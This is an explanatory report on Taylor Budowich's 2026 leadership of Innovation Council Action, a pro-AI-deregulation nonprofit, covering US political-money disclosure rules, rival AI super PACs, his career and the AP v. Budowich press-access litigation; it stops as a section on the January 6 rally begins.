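# Taylor Budowich's leadership of the Innovation Council, the pro-AI group for the 2026 US midterms

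## The appointment and how political money is disclosed in the United States

On March 29, 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's White House, came forward as the leader of Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that plans to spend more than $100 million on that year's midterm elections. The group would support candidates who favor deregulating artificial intelligence and oppose those who want stricter rules, according to Fox News's *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, endorsed the group in a statement. Axios was the first to report the story, according to Bloomberg's *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda* (Birnbaum, 2026). Popular Information published a much more hostile report, *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million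 campaign*, on March 31.

Budowich had led MAGA Inc., the main super PAC behind Trump's 2024 campaign, and left the White House in September 2025. Sacks, a technology investor, founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. His 130-day term as the White House's AI and crypto czar had just ended, in late March, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). He then took a leading seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and some reports of the launch still call him a White House adviser. The report in Popular Information, a politics newsletter founded by the journalist Judd Legum, focused on Budowich's part in promoting the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

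"Appointment" is an imprecise word for how Budowich came to lead the Innovation Council. Popular Information wrote that the AI industry had "tapped" him, while Macias called him the group's founder. Neither named a person or company that picked him. Budowich said he did not plan to reveal the contributors, and Popular Information acknowledged that it had no information about them, so its phrase "AI cash" is a reasonable guess that no public record supports.

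Budowich is not listed as a director either. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that a Utah company filing from that autumn listed three other people: Mark Woolway, the president of Craft Ventures; Brian Murray, its chief operating officer; and Chris Applegate, apparently a political fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. Craft Ventures told Hashim that it was not a donor or otherwise involved, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing is too late to show who was in charge in March.

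### The AI policy at stake

Innovation Council Action presented itself as a supporter of Trump's AI agenda. The main legislative item on that agenda is federal preemption, meaning a national law or rule that overrides state laws. Trump argued for this in an executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, and that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models. He cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" as an example. He wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead.

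A president cannot repeal a state law by decree, so the order puts pressure on the states. Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Trump also told the heads of two regulatory commissions to examine where federal rules could displace state ones. He needed Congress for a general override, so he asked advisers including Sacks to draft a recommendation for a law. They were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, or most state laws on data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

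The White House published the result on March 20, 2026, nine days before Budowich's launch. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explained in CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the document is a non-binding list of requests to Congress. The White House asked lawmakers to stop states from regulating three things:

- the development of AI;
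- the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it;
- developers' liability for what other people unlawfully do with their models.

It also asked Congress not to create a new federal AI agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). CSET reasonably inferred that the administration would like Congress to bar states from regulating these matters and then do little to regulate them itself.

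Congress had already balked at least twice. In an earlier Senate fight, all but one Republican joined every Democrat in opposing a ban on state AI regulation (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Some of the opposition to Trump therefore came from his own party, which helps explain why a group aligned with him would keep a scorecard of how far each lawmaker supports his AI agenda.

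The votes did not appear during the campaign. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as still "elusive". After Democratic gains in November, Smith (2026) judged in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws would survive the election but that a federal standard was still possible.

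### Nonprofits, super PACs and what they report

A political group's legal form largely determines whether the public can learn who funds it. Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), the tax code's designation for tax-exempt "social welfare" organizations. The IRS, the federal tax agency, allows such a group to lobby without limit for laws related to its purpose. The group may also do some campaign work, as long as that is not its primary activity.

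No fixed percentage defines a "primary" activity. The test considers all the circumstances, including money, staff time and volunteers, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for Congress by one of its research attorneys. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, received a record number of public comments and never finished the rules. Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new ones. Chung cites an old IRS ruling that a group whose primary activity was rating candidates did not qualify as a 501(c)(4), even though its criteria were nonpartisan. Chung also thinks that a group working mainly for partisan interests could jeopardize its status. Neither point rules out a scorecard of lawmakers, but a 501(c)(4) that did little else, or that worked mainly for one party's candidates, would have a weak claim to that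 status.

If the group spends money on campaigns, it may also owe a 21 percent tax on that spending or on its net investment income, whichever is less. A new nonprofit with almost no investments would owe very little.

A 501(c)(4) generally files a public return, Form 990, with the IRS each year. One schedule covers its campaign spending and lists every political committee it paid. Another lists the amount of each large gift, generally $5,000 or more, but since 2020 the group has not had to name the donors there. It keeps their names in its own records, which the IRS can ask to see. Because the donors are not publicly named, such funding is commonly called "dark money". *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, uses the term for election spending by groups that do not disclose their sources.

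A super PAC is a political committee that registers with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports. It may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, but it must name its donors and may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Super PACs emerged after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision and a related case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

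Super PACs mostly buy independent expenditures, which the FEC defines as communications that expressly call for the election or defeat of an identified candidate and are made without coordination with a candidate or party. A 501(c)(4) may also buy them, but it must then report to the FEC as well as the IRS. Popular Information's statement that Innovation Council, as a nonprofit, need not file with the FEC is therefore true only as long as the group buys no independent expenditures. The deadlines below come from the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5* and its page on super PACs, and the IRS entries come from Chung.

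| Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the report | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) to the IRS | Every year | After the accounting year closes | Campaign spending, committees paid, size of large gifts without names |
| 501(c)(4) to the FEC | Independent expenditures above $250 on one election in a year | After the end of the quarter | Details of each advertisement, and some donors |
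| 501(c)(4) to the FEC | $10,000 or more, up to the 20th day before the vote | Within 48 hours | Details of each advertisement |
| 501(c)(4) to the FEC | $1,000 or more, after the 20th day but more than 24 hours before the vote | Within 24 hours | Details of each advertisement |
| Super PAC to the FEC | More than $1,000 raised or spent in a year | Registration within 10 days, then regular reports | Donors and spending |

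Federal law requires a nonprofit that buys candidate advertising to name anyone who gave it more than $200 "for the purpose of furthering an independent expenditure". The FEC's regulation replaced "an" with "the reported", so donors had to be named only if they gave to fund the particular advertisement being reported. A federal court struck down the regulation in August 2018, and an appeals court agreed two years later. The commission deleted the text in 2022, according to the FEC's *Commission adopts interim final rule on independent expenditure reporting* (2022).

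The FEC told nonprofits to name donors who gave more than $200 if their gifts were "intended to influence elections", according to LexBlog's *FEC issues new guidance on donor disclosure for entities making independent expenditures* (2018). In July 2022, when the law firm Wiley published *FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits*, the commissioners still disagreed about how strictly to enforce this requirement. Because it depends on the donor's purpose, someone who gives to a group's general work may well not be named.

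Two of Innovation Council Action's rivals show how donor disclosure differs between super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. By mid-April it was public that all of it came from the venture capital firm a16z and its two founders, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules, had more than $50 million in hand, according to one of its leaders. Its only publicly known donor was the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million. The 501(c)(4) form conceals donors whether a group supports or opposes AI regulation.

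### Following $10 million

Suppose that a donor gives $10 million to a 501(c)(4) for its general work, and the nonprofit spends it on issue advertising, such as a television ad urging viewers to tell Congress to pass a single national AI law. The nonprofit normally reports nothing to the FEC, because the ad does not ask for a vote for or against anyone. However, the FEC requires a separate 24-hour report on "electioneering communications", which are broadcast ads that name a federal candidate in the weeks before an election, under rules that appeared in the Federal Register's *Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 Reporting* (2003). Otherwise, the only disclosure is the nonprofit's annual tax return, which lists the $10 million gift without the donor's name. Since there is no limit on lobbying, the nonprofit could spend the full $10 million on this kind of advertising.

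If the nonprofit instead buys an advertisement that tells people to vote for a candidate, it must disclose much more, and do so within two days of the broadcast, or within one day near the end of the campaign. The sample form in the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* shows that the report would name the nonprofit, the company it paid, the candidate it supported and the office sought, and would give the type of advertisement, the date and the amount. The quarterly report would name the donor only if the $10 million was meant to further independent expenditures or, under the FEC's 2018 interpretation, to influence elections. The nonprofit would also need to do enough other work to keep campaigning from becoming its primary activity.

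The nonprofit could also give the $10 million to a super PAC. The super PAC would then report the nonprofit's contribution and its own spending, and the nonprofit's tax return would later show the payment. The super PAC's donor list would include the nonprofit but not the person who gave the nonprofit the money.

When the nonprofit pays for candidate advertising or gives to a super PAC, federal records show the nonprofit's name, even if its donors stay hidden. Reporting rules for state races vary by state. Finding these records requires the right name for the group, and several are in use.

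### Four similar names

Birnbaum and Popular Information both called the group that Budowich leads "Innovation Council." Its legal name is Innovation Council Action Inc., a nonprofit formed in 2025 and registered in Utah.

Innovation Council PAC was registered with the FEC as a separate committee from the nonprofit Innovation Council Action from October 2025 until its treasurer, Charles Gantt, closed it in April 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* that the PAC had listed the nonprofit's website as its own and that Gantt was also an officer and director of the nonprofit. A spokesperson for Innovation Council Action replied that the group's spending plans were "never tied" to the PAC. The shared staff and website do not contradict that denial, because they do not show which group was to spend the $100 million.

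James Burnham launched a similarly named group, the AI Innovation Council, in July 2025, eight months before Budowich's announcement. The reports on Budowich's group by Macias, Birnbaum, Popular Information and Transformer do not mention Burnham, which neither establishes nor rules out a connection.

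## The March 2026 launch and the White House's quarrel with an earlier AI group

Investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future in August 2025, seven months before Budowich's group. It was the first big AI super PAC, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Its money came from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors in the company. Fortune (2025) described a $100 million network that would support friendly Democrats and Republicans in national and state races and oppose politicians it saw as holding the AI industry back.

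The organizers took their method from the cryptocurrency industry. According to Sledge, a super PAC called Fairshake raised a very large fund in the 2024 elections, supported allies in both parties and attacked candidates who opposed the regulations it wanted. Some of the same people paid for both efforts. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $70 million to Fairshake and similar groups in that election cycle, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York.

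Leading the Future and the White House wanted much the same AI policy, and their later quarrel was mainly about party loyalty. The super PAC's organizers favored federal AI rules over state ones, and in October 2025 they added a nonprofit, Build American AI, to run ads for that position, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that the network would mostly agree with Sacks, then the White House's AI czar.

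### Why the White House objected

In October 2025 NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy about the AI industry's donations to Leading the Future, as Transformer later recounted. This was probably because the group supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and because one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had worked for prominent Democrats. He had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

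The midterms would decide control of the House and the Senate, and a Democratic majority in either chamber could block Trump's bills and investigate his administration. Even a Democrat friendly to AI companies would count toward that majority. Vlasto's past raised a related worry because he had been an aide to one of Trump's chief opponents and now helped decide where the money went.

Much of that money came from people who also gave to Trump. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each, and in September 2025 they gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, according to Popular Information. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each, and they gave $7 million to a pro-Trump group in the 2024 cycle, the Brennan Center found. The network also had at least one well-known Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, who supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Trump's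 allies could still complain that his donors were paying for Democratic campaigns.

The industry had a good reason to support both parties. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a federal law that overrides state AI laws would need some Democratic votes. AI companies would also want such a law to survive a change of majority. Moffatt told Fox News that the network was backing "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework," a description that can include Democrats.

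Leading the Future also did less for Democrats than the complaint suggests. Popular Information reported that by mid-March 2026 the group had spent nearly as much supporting Democrats as Republicans, but that those Democrats were running in Illinois districts Republicans had little chance of winning. It had spent almost the same amount again attacking Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. It also pledged $5 million to help Republican Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, reportedly to improve its relationship with the White House. Still, the money it spent on safe Democratic seats could have gone to Republicans in close races.

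### The launch

Budowich's group did not have to keep such a balance. Axios (2026) reported on March 29 that the group's focus on Trump's priorities set it apart from other pro-industry groups. The same day, The New York Times (2026) described it as "explicitly aligned with the Trump operation" in *New Political Group to Push Trump’s A.I. Agenda in Midterms*.

Budowich told Macias that Trump was leading the race against China on AI and that the group would make sure he did not fight alone. He said "the cavalry is coming" to back policymakers who stood with the president and hold the others accountable. The others could include Republicans, since nearly all Republican senators had opposed a ban on state AI regulation. Lawmakers who supported Trump on AI may also have wanted the help. Birnbaum noted that in a Quinnipiac poll released the day after the launch, more than half of Americans thought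 AI would probably do more harm than good.

The launch reports agree on a figure of about $100 million but differ on what it would pay for. Axios presented it as the budget of an operation entering the midterms, while Birnbaum described a campaign to promote the administration's AI agenda during them. According to The New York Times, the group said it would spend at least $100 million that year on its activities, including a major advocacy push for the AI guidelines the White House had just published. Under that wording, the group could keep its promise by spending mostly on lobbying and issue advertising, and much less than $100 million on candidates' races. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum reported how the group would divide the money.

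The New York Times also reported that the group would likely start a super PAC as part of the plan. The group would have needed one if most of the $100 million was for elections, because campaigning cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. Gifts to a super PAC also count as campaigning, so the nonprofit could not safely have given most of its money to one. Donors would have had to give to the super PAC directly, and Budowich could not have kept their names private as he planned.

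It is also unclear how much of the $100 million the group had. Macias reported that it had opened a Washington office and had been raising funds since late 2025, but gave no total. The pledge was a statement of intent. Political groups and reporters use such totals loosely, as the figures for Leading the Future show. According to Axios, that network had announced by October 2025 that it had raised $100 million. In March 2026 Macias wrote that it had reported raising $50 million, while Popular Information put the total at over $125 million. Some of these totals probably include promises. The Brockmans, for example, had committed $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, but Popular Information listed only $25 million in donations from them.

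Sacks endorsed Innovation Council Action in a statement, saying it would "play a critical role" in advancing Trump's innovation agenda and adding, "We welcome its support at this important juncture," Birnbaum reported. He did not explain whom he meant by "we," and his term as AI czar had just ended. He also had a personal stake in the agenda. He co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and oversaw the March 2026 framework, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes executive branch officials. Innovation Council Action was preparing to campaign for that framework.

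Neither Macias nor Birnbaum quoted an endorsement from Trump himself, but Sacks's support probably helped with fundraising because it gave donors reason to expect that people close to the president would welcome a gift to the Innovation Council. Leading the Future could not promise that after the NBC report.

### The scorecard

Budowich's group planned to use a scorecard, a common tool among advocacy groups, to decide which candidates to support and which to oppose. According to Birnbaum, the scorecard would measure how far lawmakers had supported Trump's AI agenda.

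The group has not published a method for calculating the scores. Congressional votes would not have helped much, because almost every senator had voted the same way on the ban on state AI regulation, so that vote could not separate Trump's supporters from his opponents. Questionnaires could avoid this problem, and the New York Times reported that the group would use them to score members of Congress, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump's AI Agenda* (2026), a summary of the coverage labeled "AI Assisted". But answers to a questionnaire are promises, and a lawmaker who wants money or fears attack ads has an incentive to give the answers the group wants.

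Trump's AI agenda also combines several goals, namely a single federal framework, faster construction of data centers and a lead over China. A Republican lawmaker might support him on data centers but want the state legislature to keep regulating AI developers. That lawmaker's score would depend on how much each issue counted. A scorecard of sitting lawmakers would also leave out most challengers, who have no record in Congress.

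A Democrat who wanted a national AI standard could qualify for Leading the Future's support but might do badly on a list that measured agreement with Trump. Popular Information wrote that Innovation Council was "dedicated to boosting Republican candidates." In their launch reports, Macias and Birnbaum described its criteria only in terms of AI policy and support for Trump's agenda. Such criteria would favor Republicans in practice, but the reports mention no rule against helping Democrats.

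It is unclear whether the group ever finished the scorecard. Macias, citing Axios, wrote that the group had already developed it. Birnbaum wrote a day after the launch that the group was still compiling scorecards, and in mid-April Axios still described their use as a plan. In June Transformer found that the group's visible activity was mainly YouTube and social media posts. In November Hashim described broader activity, including an event and a newly registered lobbyist. Neither mentioned a published scorecard or found any federal election spending that one could have guided.

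The group may have used a scorecard privately, for example in its lobbying. The announcement alone could also have had some effect, because lawmakers who believe a group with $100 million is scoring them may be more careful about opposing it.

### Why Budowich, and who chose him

Popular Information wrote that Trump's allies were "reportedly irked" that AI money was not going exclusively to promote his agenda, and that the new group and Budowich's involvement were "designed to placate those concerns." The newsletter cited no source for the second claim. Transformer wrote more cautiously that Innovation Council "was seen as a solution to this problem," but did not say who saw it that way. Budowich's own stated reason was that Trump needed support.

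The explanation has no source, but Budowich's background makes it believable. Stephen Miller, one of Trump's closest advisers, called him "one of the true MAGA faithful," according to Popular Information. Allies who distrusted Vlasto because of his years with Schumer would not have had that worry about a man who had just left Trump's White House. Budowich had also run MAGA Inc. and Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump nonprofit that did not disclose its donors, as the Brennan Center noted. That gave him experience with the combination of nonprofit and super PAC that the new group was expected to adopt. These are reasons someone might have wanted him for the job, but they do not show why he was picked.

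The reported timing makes it less likely that the quarrel led to the group. According to Hoodline, The New York Times reported that the project grew out of conversations between Sacks and Budowich in the summer of 2025, when both men worked on Trump's staff. Budowich left in September. Leading the Future was only just starting that summer, and its year-end FEC report covers the period from August 15, 2025 (Leading the Future, 2026). NBC did not report the White House's displeasure until October. If Hoodline's summary is accurate, Sacks and Budowich may have had the idea before the quarrel, unless White House staff had already heard about Leading the Future's plans and disliked them. The quarrel could still have helped Budowich raise money later.

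Reports differ on how Budowich came to lead the group. According to Macias, he founded it. According to Popular Information, the AI industry recruited him. The conversations Hoodline describes suggest that he and Sacks may have developed the project together.

The known officers and directors fit the first and third accounts better than the second. Charles Gantt, an officer and director of the nonprofit in spring 2026, was also the treasurer of MAGA Inc., according to Transformer. That points to Budowich's circle. Two of the three directors named in the later Utah filing were executives at Sacks's firm, which points to Sacks. But both men's associates may have joined after the group started, and people can join a board without having a say over who leads the group.

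The evidence for recruitment by "the AI industry" is weaker. Sacks is a technology investor, so the phrase would be partly true if he was involved, but it suggests a collective decision by AI companies that no source documents. The companies also disagree with one another and with him. Hashim reported that in the autumn of 2026 Sacks opposed AI companies that wanted the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and that the group repeated his arguments. Those companies were presumably not directing the group's messages at that point, though other companies or investors may still have funded the group.

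The nonprofit's 2025 incorporation papers and annual tax returns could narrow the question. The incorporation papers should show who signed them, although that is often a lawyer. The tax returns should list the group's officers and their pay, which could show when Budowich took a formal position and whether the group paid him. The public copies would not name donors, so the returns might not show whether an AI company's money came with a request that he be in charge.

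## Budowich's career from the Tea Party Express to the White House

Budowich was 36 when he came forward as the leader of Innovation Council Action. He had worked in Republican politics for about 15 years, mostly as a spokesman and manager of political groups, with only short periods in government. His closest preparation was running the super PAC MAGA Inc. and a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors.

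### The Tea Party Express and Florida

Budowich grew up in Sacramento, California, where his father repaired washing machines and his mother was a bookkeeper. By 2011 he had interned for Democratic congresswoman Doris Matsui and Sacramento mayor Heather Fargo. He was studying at the American University in Cairo when the 2011 revolution forced him to leave Egypt.

Back in Sacramento, he contacted Sal Russo, a Republican consultant. Russo ran the Tea Party Express, a group that supported the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against federal spending and taxes. Budowich joined the group that year. He was a spokesman by August 2012, communications director by the end of 2013 and executive director by June 2014, at age 24. He led its national bus tours and organized rallies for sympathetic politicians, including Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz and Florida congressman Ron DeSantis.

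In September 2017, Budowich went to work for Watchdog PAC, the political committee of Florida House Speaker Richard Corcoran. The news site Florida Politics saw the hire as the best sign yet that Corcoran would run for governor in 2018. Corcoran's prospects faded once Ron DeSantis entered the race, and Budowich moved to DeSantis's campaign. After DeSantis won, Budowich served for a time as his deputy policy director for education and worked on removing Common Core, a set of school standards shared by many states.

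### Working for the Trumps

Reporters give Budowich different titles for his work on Trump's 2020 campaign. Popular Information called him a senior adviser who served as chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr., ProPublica described him as a close adviser to Trump Jr., and others have called him a campaign spokesman. He could have held all of these roles at different times.

After Trump lost, Budowich helped lead Save the U.S. Senate PAC, a super PAC that Trump Jr.'s aides set up for the January 2021 Senate runoffs in Georgia. This gave him some experience with super PACs before MAGA Inc. existed. In the same weeks, he directed advertising for the January 6 rally, and he later sued the Select Committee over his bank records.

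By the summer of 2021 Budowich was advising Max Miller, a former Trump aide running for Congress in Ohio, and had joined Tudor Dixon's campaign for governor of Michigan. That July he became communications director of Save America, the committee Trump used to raise money after leaving office. He spoke for Trump in that role until late 2022. He and Donald Trump Jr. also founded a news aggregation app, which launched in March 2022.

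### MAGA Inc. and Securing American Greatness

Politico reported on September 23, 2022, that Trump's allies were starting the super PAC MAGA Inc., with his support, and had named Budowich executive director. This was before that year's midterms and before Trump announced his presidential campaign in November. Popular Information therefore dates the group too late when it says Budowich "founded" it during the 2024 election. Birnbaum's wording, that Budowich "previously led" the group, is safer. Budowich may well have helped to set it up, but the 2022 report supports calling him its first executive director rather than its sole founder.

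When Trump announced his campaign, he did not keep Budowich as his spokesman. Budowich headed MAGA Inc., and the ban on coordination prevented him from also advising the campaign. DeSantis, Budowich's former employer, ran against Trump for the nomination. In June 2023, Budowich appeared before the federal grand jury that indicted Trump over classified documents.

In June 2024, The New York Times reported that MAGA Inc. said it had taken in nearly $70 million in May. In a memo, Budowich called Pennsylvania critical to Trump's chances and said the super PAC would use its resources to draw Black and Hispanic voters away from the Democrats. His advertising concentrated on Pennsylvania, Georgia, Nevada and Arizona.

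In August 2024 Politico reported that MAGA Inc. planned a $100 million advertising campaign. Budowich later promised the same amount for a whole year of work on AI, so the pledge was within the range of what he had managed before. The money might be harder to raise, though, because donors to Innovation Council Action would be paying to promote one part of a sitting president's agenda rather than helping to elect a president.

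At the end of May 2024, some 20 months after the super PAC MAGA Inc. launched, Politico described Securing American Greatness as a new "dark money" group supporting Trump. Popular Information also credits Budowich with founding this group. In this case the timing fits, and he did run it.

Running the two groups together let donors choose whether to give publicly or privately. The Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. is public because it went to the super PAC. They made it a year after Budowich left, so it is not evidence that he raised money from them.

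MAGA Inc., a super PAC, had operated for more than a year and a half before the nonprofit joined it. Budowich began the Innovation Council with a nonprofit instead, Innovation Council Action, and a super PAC was expected to follow. He therefore started with the form less suited to election spending.

Budowich also had a simpler task at MAGA Inc., which worked mainly to elect Trump in a handful of states. The Innovation Council would have to choose among hundreds of congressional candidates, many of them Republicans who disagreed with Trump about state AI laws. His work at MAGA Inc. shows that he could run a large advertising operation, but it is weaker evidence that he could pick the right races for an issue campaign.

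Budowich left MAGA Inc. in August 2024 to join Trump's campaign. That month, The Wall Street Journal reported on a $20 million effort he had co-founded to reach young men.

### The White House

On November 13, 2024, a week after the election, Trump announced that Budowich would be his deputy chief of staff for communications and personnel. Budowich also became cabinet secretary, the official who handles the White House's dealings with the heads of government departments.

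He sometimes argued for a less combative line. Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan write in *Regime Change* (2026) that, before the inauguration, Budowich persuaded Trump not to call the people who took part in the attack on the Capitol "hostages" in his speech.

The best-documented episode of his time in office is the exclusion of Associated Press (AP) journalists, who work for a news agency that supplies outlets worldwide. It led to a lawsuit that bears his name, and the court record includes his written declarations.

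### The exclusion of the Associated Press

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The AP said it would keep using the old name while acknowledging the new one. The AP's choice mattered to the White House because many writers and editors follow its usage guide, the AP Stylebook.

On February 11, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called in the AP's chief White House correspondent, Zeke Miller, and told him that, at Trump's direction, the AP could no longer enter the Oval Office with the press pool until it changed the Stylebook, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). The pool is a small group of journalists who cover the president where the whole press corps won't fit and share their material with other outlets. It has 21 members for most events inside the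 White House and 13 on Air Force One. The AP had held two permanent places in it for more than a century.

Budowich announced the policy in stronger terms on February 14. He wrote on X that the First Amendment protected the AP's "right to irresponsible and dishonest reporting" but did not guarantee "unfettered access to limited spaces, like the Oval Office and Air Force One." The White House then kept the AP off a presidential flight to Florida.

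Budowich announced and defended the ban, but the evidence does not show that he made the decision. Leavitt had told Miller that it came from Trump, and Trump later said publicly that he was keeping the AP out over its use of "Gulf of Mexico". Budowich's name heads the case because the AP listed him first when it sued him, Leavitt and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on February 21. It sued all three in their official capacities, so the case could continue after he left the government.

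#### What the trial judge decided

On February 24, Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, refused to issue an emergency order. But he warned the White House that the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025) by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported the AP in court. The next day Leavitt announced that the White House would choose the pool's members itself, taking over from an independent association of White House correspondents.

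In his declarations, Budowich argued that the AP was still eligible for the pool, like any other outlet with a hard pass, the standard White House press pass. He also gave figures to show that many journalists do not get into large events. When the French president visited, 310 people asked to attend the press conference in the East Room, the largest of the rooms at issue, and 136 got in. For the British prime minister's visit, 308 asked and 172 got in.

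McFadden did not accept that these facts explained the AP's treatment. He found that the AP's eligibility depended on changing its wording, and the government's lawyer said in court that the AP was being passed over because it would not use the new name. Other outlets in the pool still wrote "Gulf of Mexico". McFadden concluded that the White House had singled out the AP because of the Stylebook. He also found that the White House had systematically kept the AP's text reporters out of large events and given its photographers less access than their competitors. The AP's witnesses testified to this, and the government called no witnesses to rebut them.

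On April 8 McFadden ordered the White House to stop excluding the AP because of its viewpoint. Officials could still exclude journalists for other reasons, close an event to all of them, or choose whom to give interviews and whose questions to answer. But if they opened a room to some journalists, they could not exclude others for their views.

The AP gained little from this victory. The White House kept it out of the Oval Office again on April 14, and the next day abolished the place in the press pool reserved for news agencies. McFadden declined to intervene because the new policy was neutral on its face and he accepted the White House's statement that it had not excluded the AP over its viewpoint while his order was in force.

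#### The appeal

On June 6, 2025, an appeals panel suspended most of McFadden's order by two votes to one. The disagreement, set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), was over whether the Oval Office counts as property that the government has opened, even selectively, to private speakers. American courts do not let the government exclude people from such property for their views. McFadden thought the Oval Office became such property when the press pool was inside.

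Judge Neomi Rao, joined by Judge Gregory Katsas, disagreed. She wrote that reporters are in the Oval Office to observe the president at work, and that the White House has not opened the room for them to speak in. She compared admission to the pool with a presidential interview, arguing that Trump may sit down with Laura Ingraham, a conservative television host, without owing the same to Rachel Maddow, a liberal one. Rao also thought McFadden's order interfered with the president's control over his own workspaces.

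The panel did reject the White House's argument that the dispute was too political for judges to decide, and it left McFadden's order in force for the East Room, which holds many more journalists. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented and would have kept the whole order in place.

Budowich called the ruling "a great victory for democracy!" on X, according to Townhall, a conservative news site. But the panel had decided only which rules would apply during the appeal. On July 22, the full court declined to reconsider the suspension. It noted that the panel's order set no precedent and did not settle the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Associated Press v. Budowich*.

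The appeals court heard arguments on the main appeal on November 24, 2025. The case was still "ongoing" ten months later, according to *A White House press ban was lifted this week* (Boone, 2026), so no court has finally decided whether the policy Budowich defended was lawful.

A similar question arose in September 2026, a year after Budowich left, when Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House grounds. A different judge, Timothy Kelly, found in October that this was "unlawful viewpoint discrimination", according to ABC News' *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent* (2026). His ruling does not decide the AP's case, because the 2026 ban went further by taking hard passes from some journalists, whereas the AP's journalists had kept theirs. After Kelly's orders, the three outlets complained that the White House was still keeping them out of the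 pool.

Budowich publicly defended withholding access from the AP because it would not adopt Trump's wording. In his plan for the Innovation Council, he similarly promised to hold accountable the policymakers who did not stand with Trump on AI. The legal difference is large because the First Amendment restricts what government officials may do to people for their views, while a private group is free to support or oppose politicians for theirs.

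### After the White House

Axios reported on September 24, 2025, that Budowich would leave for the private sector, and he left by October 1. Leavitt and Steven Cheung, the communications director, took over parts of his job. By spring 2026 he was leading Innovation Council Action and had founded a lobbying firm, The Sovereign Advisors.

The firm could give AI companies a second way to pay for Budowich's help, one easier to trace than a gift to the nonprofit. A firm that lobbies the federal government must generally register with Congress and name its lobbying clients, although it need not register clients who pay only for advice. Neither Birnbaum nor Popular Information mentioned the firm when they covered the group's launch, and it is unclear whether any of the firm's clients is an AI company.

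## The advertising for the January 6 rally

At the end of 2020, Budowich helped a Trump fundraiser spend a wealthy donor's money on a rally that Trump had called in Washington for January 6, 2021. Congress met that day to count the electoral votes that made Joe Biden president. Trump spoke on the Ellipse, a park just south of the White House, and told the crowd to go to the Capitol. Some of his supporters broke into the building and interrupted the count for hours.

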